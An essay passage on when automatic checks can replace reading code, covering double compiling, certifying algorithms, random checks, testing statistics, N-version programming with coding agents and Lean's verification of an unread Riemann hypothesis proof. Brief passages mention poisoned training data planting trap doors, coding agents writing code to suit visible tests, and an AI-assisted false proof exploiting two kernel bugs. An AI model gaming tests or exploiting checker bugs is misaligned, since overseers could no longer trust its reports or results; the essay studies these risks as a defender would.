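Wheeler's remedy was to establish that a compiler matches its source, then let people read the source. For a model, the nearest thing to source is its training data and the code that trained it. If a laboratory repeated the whole training and got exactly the same numbers, that would be good evidence that nobody had tampered with the finished model, though the repetition would be expensive and technically difficult. But nobody can read all the training data, and even someone who had would not know what the model had learned from it.

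Unlike Thompson's compiler, coding models produce source code, so a reader could see a trap door that a model wrote into a login program. Thompson's victims could not have found his by reading the source, however carefully they read. People lose this advantage if they stop reading the code and don't replace reading with another check. Even if they find a flaw, reading may not show who or what was responsible for it. A missing password check looks the same whether it was left out through carelessness or because someone tampered with the training data.

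Wheeler's comparison would not reliably detect tampering if a second model replaced the second compiler, because two models can write different but correct programs for the same request. Asked for a function that adds two 32-bit numbers, one model might write a function that returns a 64-bit total, and another might write one that reports an error when the total is too large. Both are reasonable answers to the request, so the difference between them is not evidence of tampering.

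Wheeler's two compilers also produce different machine code at first. But what they produce is itself a compiler, and its source determines exactly what it must output when it compiles s, so the outputs of this second stage match. Two login programs from two models have no such second stage. People can run both programs on the same inputs and compare what they do, but a million matching results would not rule out a secret password that nobody tried. Proving that the programs agree on every input would rule it out if one of them were clean. Such a proof is often very hard, and no method can provide one for all programs. Requiring one would also reject correct programs that made different choices where the request allowed them.

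In his dissertation, Wheeler considers a similar objection to his own method. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that his test depends on how the compilers handle one input, the compiler source, while Knight and Leveson's programs had to work on every permitted input. He adds that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same elaborate, self-copying trap door by accident.

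Neither reply works for two coding models. The programs they write have to be right for every input that users or attackers may supply. The models may also make correlated errors, because they learn from much of the same public code. An attacker would normally need access to both compilers to plant the same trap door in them, but someone who published enough flawed code might influence two models without breaking into the companies that make them.

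Developers can still use Wheeler's double-compiling test on the tools that compile code written by a model. If a coding agent writes a login program and developers compile it with a compiler that has passed the test, they have good reason to think the compiler has not added a secret password, but the agent may have written one into the source code.

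## When can a check take the place of reading?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Few people could quickly name two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. When a number has many hundreds of digits, even the largest computers can fail to find its factors, while multiplying them still takes a fraction of a second. The person checking doesn't need to know anything about the program that found the factors, because the multiplication shows they are right even if the program is full of bugs or contains a secret password.

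### Answers that come with evidence

Anyone can check a pair of factors by multiplying them, but many programs answer only yes or no. Suppose a manager wants to split a team into two shifts so that no two people who have quarrelled share a shift. If a program answers only that no such split exists, the manager has nothing to check.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that the program should also output a witness, meaning evidence that proves the answer right and is easy to check. If a split exists, the witness is the split itself. If none exists, the witness is a ring of people, odd in number, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Take a ring of five: Ann, Bob, Carla, Dev and Eve. If Ann works days, Bob has to work nights, Carla days, Dev nights and Eve days. But Eve has also quarrelled with Ann, so no split can work. (Mathematicians would describe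 the team as a graph, the split as a two-colouring and the ring as an odd cycle.)

A certifying algorithm returns a witness with every answer, and a separate checker accepts the answer only if the witness proves it is right for the given input. For example, a program might report that a network can't be split into two groups with every link running between them, and return as its witness a ring with an odd number of links. The manager has to understand why an odd ring rules out a split, which takes a few sentences to explain. Only the programmer needs to know that every network that can't be split contains such a ring, because the program must always be able to find one.

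Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to favour this approach after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. One LEDA program tested whether networks could be drawn without any lines crossing, and it wrongly rejected some that could. Its method had a well-known proof, but the program implemented the method incorrectly. Users had accepted the program's answers partly because they knew about the proof. Mehlhorn and Näher corrected the program and made it supply witnesses. By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for some common problems they knew of no suitable witness.

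### Checks that use chance

A random test can sometimes replace a witness. Suppose a program multiplies two tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and returns a third table, C. Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B. If A and B each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries, and the ordinary method uses 1,000 multiplications for each, or a billion in all. Repeating them all would be a slow way to check C.

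In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a cheaper one. The checker picks a list x of 1,000 random zeros and ones, then tests whether

A(Bx) = Cx.

Multiplying a table by a list takes a million multiplications, and the test does this three times, so each round takes about three million. If C is correct, the two sides always agree. A small example shows what happens when it isn't:

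```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     correct product = 19 22     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8                       43 50         43 51
```

If x is (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. If x is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), and the test misses it. The result depends on the second number in x because the error is in the second column.

The same reasoning works for a table of any size. If an entry in C is wrong, one number in x multiplies that entry's column. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of the error, whatever the rest of x contains. The gap therefore can't be zero in both cases, so each round has at least an even chance of exposing a wrong table. After 20 rounds with fresh random lists, a wrong table has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) chance of passing. Those rounds take 60 million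 multiplications, 6 percent of the original billion.

The calculation assumes that whoever produced C could not predict x. Someone who knew that x would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C and still pass the check.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) began a general theory of program checkers, which may run the suspect program on further inputs to see whether its answers are consistent. For example, suppose a program reports that networks G and H differ by more than their labels. The checker picks G or H at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the shuffled copy matches G, without revealing which network was picked. If the networks really differ, a correct program will report a match for every copy of G and for no copy of H. If they are the same, the copies give no clue about which network they came from, so the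 program has only a 50% chance of passing each round. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of accepting a wrong report to less than one in a million.

McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan let a checker be a complicated program but still assume it is correct. They want checkers simple enough for people to write without mistakes or to prove correct.

### When the check leaves something out

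A simple check can pass a program that is wrong. Suppose a check on a sorting program confirms only that no entry in the result is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returned "1, 2, 3" would pass. The check must also confirm that the result contains exactly the same entries as the original list, which takes more work.

McConnell and colleagues describe a solution by Gerhard Goos that combines a check with a little reading. Many sorting programs move entries only by calling a short routine that swaps two of them. If that routine is correct and nothing else alters the list, the program can't lose or add an entry. A person can read the routine, which takes fewer than three lines in most languages, and use an automatic check to confirm that the list is in order.

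All these methods test one answer at a time. Someone has to run the check every time and decide what to do if an answer fails, which could be difficult in the middle of a flight. A proof about the program itself can cover every run in advance. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a way for the core of an operating system to accept programs from strangers on this basis. They called it proof-carrying code, and it works as follows:

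1. The user publishes a safety policy, which sets out what a program may do.
2. The producer writes the program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's own software works out from the program and the policy what needs proving, then checks that the attached proof establishes it.
4. If so, the user can run the program any number of times without further safety checks.

The code's producer has to find the proof, which is the hard part. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the user has to rely only on a simple proof checker and on the policy being sound. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

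Necula's main example is a short assembly-language program that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the program reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns a whole number, but not that the number is the right total. A program that returned 0 for every list would meet the same requirements. Necula also chose to ignore what happens when a total is too large for the machine, the kind of simplification that let Bentley prove a faulty binary search correct.

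No automatic checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it does what its users want. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The same limit applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

The sum function shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program adds two numbers, x and y, correctly. For any program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q and then returns x + y. The new program adds correctly exactly when Q stops, so the checker could also tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

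The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but they have far too many possible states for a checker to try them all. In practice, an automatic checker must sometimes reject good code, approve bad code or fail to give an answer. Proof-carrying code rejects every program without a valid proof, including safe programs whose producers could not find one.

### What a run of successful tests proves

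Tests can be useful when nobody has a proof. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive in use, and testers choose n of those inputs at random. The chance that every test succeeds is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a program's failure rate p is one in 1,000, its chance of passing all of n = 3,000 tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or 4.97 percent. A program that fails more often would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. This is what statisticians mean when they say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. More generally, n tests without a failure support a rate below about 3/n, because this chance falls to 5 percent when p is close to 3/n. This is called the "rule of three".

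The rule applies only if the tests resemble actual use. If testers draw both inputs to the 32-bit sum function at random from its whole range, about a quarter of the totals will not fit, and they will notice the fault almost immediately. If they choose only numbers up to 1,000, they could run a billion tests without seeing it. Testers also need a way to know the right answers, and they have to start counting again whenever someone changes the program. The calculation also fails if whoever wrote the code could see the tests and write code to suit them, as coding agents sometimes do.

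For the most dangerous systems, even perfect tests would take too long. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this argument for systems such as aircraft controls. It considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. Testers running one copy of a system that just met this requirement would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

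Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could fix bugs as they found them and project the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, even at ten tests a second.

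The testing time needed depends on how often the software has to act. Aircraft controls may process ten inputs a second. For a system that received one input a day, each tested in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives about 16 months of testing instead of 1.14 million years. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to test, and that checking each answer takes time too. Still, testers can sometimes run a once-a-day program more times than it will ever run in use.

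### Reading a sample

A team that can't read all its code might read some of it, as Schluntz's chief executive spot-checks the accounts. Suppose 5 percent of a large number of files contain a fault, and a reviewer reads 20 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one faulty file is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

If the reviewer spots only half the faults in the files they read, the chance falls to about 40 percent. For a reviewer who never missed a fault, reading 59 files would raise the chance to 95 percent.

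A reviewer who reads a sample of this size can reasonably judge whether faults are common, but will probably miss one that somebody has planted. If an attacker has altered one of 1,000 files, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 2 percent chance of reading the altered one, and would have to read 950 to have a 95 percent chance.

Reviewers can do much better if they know where a fault could do harm. Suppose only 30 of the 1,000 files can reach customers' passwords, and the operating system blocks the rest. Reading those 30 would cover every place where the code could steal a password directly. The reviewers then depend on that barrier, but they can test it separately, and one barrier may protect many programs. An attacker can ignore a restriction that exists only in a design document.

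### Programs that fail together

Instead of reading a program, a team could have three people write it separately, run all three versions and accept the answer that at least two of them give. Engineers call this N-version programming. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is about

3 × (1/1,000,000)²,

or three in a trillion. The team could then claim a reliability that no amount of testing could have shown directly.

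Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the experiment that Wheeler discusses in his dissertation. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, with no communication between the universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile to intercept a threat. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) points out that each program got a different set of tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

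Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, failing on an average of seven inputs in 10,000. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have by chance, so multiplying two versions' failure rates doesn't give the chance that both will fail.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 programs never failed on the million inputs that followed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

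Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller one can sometimes contain them. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), while the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the maximum radius is 6, a program with this mistake will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

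The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' tools. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs written in different languages. In 146 pairs, both programs failed on at least one input, and in 81 of those they failed on exactly the same inputs. A team checking its Python program against a Rust version could easily have got the same wrong answer from both.

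Voting still helped on average. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, and groups of three failed on 131. But one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Voting did not correct the geometry mistake when at least two of the three programs shared it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is worthwhile. That seems right for catching the occasional bad program, but their results don't support multiplying failure rates.

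More experiments could not justify multiplying the versions' failure rates for very reliable systems either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see two versions fail together. They might then conclude that the failures were independent and overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

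### Conditions for leaving code unread

A check can replace reading, for the purpose of knowing that code works, if five conditions hold:

- The specification captures what matters. "Never charge a customer twice" is not enough for a payment routine, because a routine that never charged anyone would satisfy it.
- The check is sound, which means that it approves only work that meets the specification, or has a known and acceptably small chance of error, as Freivalds's test does.
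- The check covers the situations the code will meet in use, including any that an attacker might choose.
- The checker is independent. It doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the code, and the writer can't influence it or predict its random choices.
- The trusted base is small enough for someone to examine thoroughly, whether it is a few lines that compare two numbers or the core of a proof assistant.

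A team could meet most of these conditions for an unread payment routine without proving anything about it. Each night, a short program could compare the bank's record of charges with the shop's record of orders. The comparison covers every actual payment, and the routine has no control over the bank's record. The comparison finds a double charge only after it has happened, but the shop can refund the money.

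The comparison would not reveal that the routine was also sending card numbers to a stranger, and a refund would not undo that. The team could prevent this by running the routine on a machine that can connect only to the bank, then test the restriction by trying to connect elsewhere from that machine. If the routine also has to send receipts by email, the restriction needs an exception, and someone has to check what goes into the emails. The simplest way may be to read the code that writes them.

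## Does a machine-checked proof remove the need to understand?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one had read. He and Claude had written it in the proof assistant Lean, and it ran to about 17 million lines. He released no version in ordinary mathematical prose, though he says in his announcement that he generated one for his own amusement and it passed 250,000 pages. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Other mathematicians therefore had only a computer check on which to decide whether to believe the theorem. By the next day Lean's users had certified the proof as correct.

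The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. This function takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another complex number. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of ½, which puts tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the whole statement takes two lines of code. It amounts to this, for every complex number s:

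if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = ½,

where Re(s) means the real part of s. The exception for 1 looks odd, because zeta has no value there. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta one at 1 and the statement then excludes that point.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to interpret the claim that Lean has checked a proof. His post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions to ask, especially when an AI wrote the code:

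1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen its wording, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. To check that it proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and what it needs from Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the one Alpöge's library proves and found that they matched exactly.

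Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he compiled all 175,187 files without an error. He confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones, which rules out a quiet change to the definition of zeta. He also listed the axioms the theorem relies on, because someone could "prove" anything in Lean by adding it as an axiom. He found only the three standard ones that most of Mathlib uses.

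Lean code can run other code while it compiles, so a malicious proof might interfere with its own check. To prevent this, the checkers worked on an export, a data file of about 62 gigabytes that contains the proof's steps and nothing that can run. Several programs then checked the proof, either from the export or module by module:

| Checker | Written in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
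| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the export in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who reports the same verdict in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude had written the proof, but in these checks it only started the checkers and collected their output. Both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work, and anyone with a large enough computer can run con-leche in under four minutes.

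### The part that someone has to read

Buzzard illustrates his question about the statement with this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The Lean statement appears to say that no cube is the sum of two cubes, and likewise for every higher power. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a false statement can still be properly formed.

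Nobody could prove this version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had also required n to be less than 3, no number would meet both conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, warns that a certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its readers think. It therefore advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI writes all their proofs.

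A correct proof can also prove a lesser theorem than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and for around 38 of them the code does not include even a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

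Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy because Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. The AI company Axiom has formally proved a theorem that needs far more definitions, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the list leaves nothing out, since an omission would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

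Lean's acceptance of a translated proof doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem in Lean can still be true, but someone who studies the written proof to learn its method can't rely on Lean to have checked that method. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing only the Lean proof.

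### A false disproof that Lean accepted

The question about the kernel was topical because Lean had accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that summer. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, produced with help from AI, on 25 July.

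*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains the error. Lean gives every expression a type, such as "whole number", and the kernel should reject any expression whose parts have the wrong types. For some complicated definitions, called nested inductive types, the kernel builds an auxiliary type and checks that. If the original definition had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the proof's author had supplied for it. By putting an expression of the wrong type there, someone could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows logically.

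Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. Ordinary users were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, because the part of Lean that reads their code catches the wrong type. Kumar's proof bypassed that part and sent its definition straight to the kernel.

More worryingly, nanoda had accepted the disproof too. Nanoda handled the nested types correctly, but the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to exploit both bugs at once. Nanoda's developers had learned of their bug and fixed it only a week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since an attacker needed two different bugs, but that users must keep all of them up to date.

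Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He would rather keep kernels small by starting from a few axioms and deriving features such as nested types from them, so that a mistake in those features could never produce a contradiction.

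De Moura's postmortem, two days later, gave a partial answer. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes the AI found. So nanoda did not share those mistakes, though nobody had discovered them by running it. Developers then fixed another kernel bug, and according to Lean's release notes, nanoda had accepted the same bogus proof as the kernel. Separately written kernels can therefore fail together, as Knight and Leveson found with other programs that different people wrote to do the same job.

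Bugs outside Lean's kernel can mislead people as well. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a tiny, meaningless proof as correct by exploiting a function that cuts up strings of text. The flaw affected versions up to 4.33.1, the version in which Alpöge released his proof. That is a good reason to value the check of the exported steps by nanoda, which is written in another language.

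Lean's developers responded to the summer's bugs by proving things about the checkers. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a checker, con-leche, and proved that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a bug in the compiler that built con-leche could still make it go wrong. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way. Wheeler gives much the same reason for using two compilers.

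The arrangement is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. Claude also wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the theorem, because a proof that exploited an error would have had to get past two checkers written by people, the official kernel and nanoda, as well as the checkers that came with proofs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

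### An argument from the 1970s

Philosophers and computer scientists had been arguing about unread proofs for almost fifty years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could check by hand. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the whole proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon and come to accept "Simon says" as a justification in their papers. He argued that relying on a computer has the same form, though with better evidence behind it, and that it brings experiment into mathematics. Burge later opposed this view, arguing that people are entitled to accept a computer's output by default.

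In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs". They pointed out that published proofs are often wrong. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work. The three argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into a verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED", and they saw little reason to believe the result.

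James Fetzer made a different objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. But a running program is a physical process, and Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a physical process will do.

The Riemann proof counts against the main point of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, because mathematicians had excellent grounds for believing the theorem before anyone had read, explained or simplified its proof. There was still plenty of social activity around it. Experts had vetted the statement, rival programmers had written checkers and tried to break them, and dozens of people had repeated the compilation, but only machines had checked the argument itself. Lipton (2020) had already remarked in *the future of mathematics* that his old argument was now "flipped", with people asking whether mathematics should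 become more like programming.

Tymoczko was right that belief in a machine-checked theorem depends partly on evidence that machines worked properly. But someone who checks a long proof by hand also depends on memory and attention, which fail more often than several kernels running on different computers. Fetzer's objection applies to those kernels, because they run on physical machines, but not to the theorem, which would be true even if every computer broke down. The objection is a greater problem for software, because a program still has to run on a machine after someone has proved it correct.

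None of this helps anyone understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but called solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Thomas Hales, whose proof about packing spheres took some 20 person-years to formalise, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he cares most that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilisation can depend on it. The two positions are compatible. An engineer or a mathematician who only needs to use the Riemann hypothesis can do so now, but someone who hopes to adapt its proof to another problem needs to know how the proof works.

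People have been slower to understand the proof than to become certain of it. Within two days Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide to it in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI tools, but the guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 further claims and proves none of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. All six kernels that Rubinstein ran accepted it. The shorter version is no more certain in principle, but people have a far better chance of learning something from it.

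In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that a certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for working through one's own doubts, because mathematicians sharpen their intuitions by trying to refute a claim and seeing why they can't. Hardwig would reply that relying on authority is often the rational choice. That addresses whether to believe verified results, but a mathematician who always relied on authority would get no practice in working through doubts.

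### When proof becomes cheap

Cost used to be the main obstacle to proving software correct. The seL4 operating system kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works this out as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of the program. He says that for most systems, the bugs were expected to cost less than the proof.

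Kleppmann predicted that AI would change this, because writing proofs suits language models unusually well. If a model writes nonsense, it does no harm, since the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code, and he looks forward to ignoring the code altogether, as programmers ignore machine code. Since then, writing proofs has become much faster, at least in mathematics. Hales reports that Anthropic's system wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In software, slides from a 2026 talk about Lean describe a 39,000-line verification of the checker that enforces memory rules in Move, a language for financial contracts. The verification took 27 working days with Claude's help, instead of an estimated five or six months. People still had to supply the new proof strategies.

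In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura similarly argues that AI-written code needs proof because a capable enough system can tailor code to pass any fixed set of tests. He has an obvious interest in people using Lean, but his main example is public, so anyone can check it.

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used library that compresses data, from C into Lean. Claude first wrote a readable version and ran it on zlib's existing tests, which it passed. Then it proved several theorems about the code. The most important one is that, for any data d of less than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level,

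decompress(compress(d, level)) = d.

Anyone who compresses data with this program can get exactly the same data back. Claude had little human guidance and no special training in proof. The size limit came from how Claude constructed the proof, and a later version lets the user choose the maximum instead.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that compressed data is any smaller, since two functions that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the equation. It covers only data that this program compressed, not damaged files or files that an attacker designed to cause trouble. It doesn't limit how much time or memory the program uses, and it applies to the Lean version, not to the C library in existing systems. The evidence on some of these points still comes from tests.

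### The difficulty that remains

Both Kleppmann and de Moura accept that people will have to make sure the specification is right. Kleppmann expects this to need expertise and careful thought but to be much easier than writing the proof. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For Bloch's binary search, the slow program could be a loop that looks at every entry in turn. An attempt to prove that the two programs always agree, with 32-bit integers like the machine's, would have failed until someone fixed the midpoint calculation.

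The shortcut works well for searching, sorting and compression, where people can easily state the right answer. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that most real software is like this. They thought the specification for a practical program would be about as long and untidy as the program itself, full of special cases and decisions about what users should see. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state, however long its proof, but a company's rules for refunds, taxes and discounts might take hundreds of pages, and someone would have to notice if one rule was missing. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) hopes that formal methods will let people check only the question, here the specification, while a machine checks the answer, but a specification for software like this may be too long for anyone to check with confidence.

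A specification can also omit something its writers took for granted. De Moura gives the example of encryption code that always produces the right output but whose timing reveals the secret key. A proof that the output is correct would not expose this leak, so someone must also think to ask for a proof that the running time never depends on the key.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested three systems that had machine-checked proofs and ran across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the researchers had specifically searched there. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine.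 Three were in specifications, including one that failed to guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once, which matters to a customer who clicks "pay". The last two were in the verification tools, which could report success when the check had failed.

These results are good evidence for proof, since the proved parts held up under a determined search for bugs. CompCert's record is similar. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool to test the places where verified and unverified code meet, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

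More recent cases follow the same pattern. Someone who attacked a program verified in Lean found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One let an attacker disable the program, which the specification hadn't ruled out. The other was in Lean's runtime, which supports every Lean program as it runs. Compilers are also part of the trusted base, and trying to prove things about them can help find their faults. In December 2026 Anthropic described asking Claude to prove that Rust's safety rules work. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the failed attempts led to dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that obeys all the rules but reads memory it has already given up. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years.

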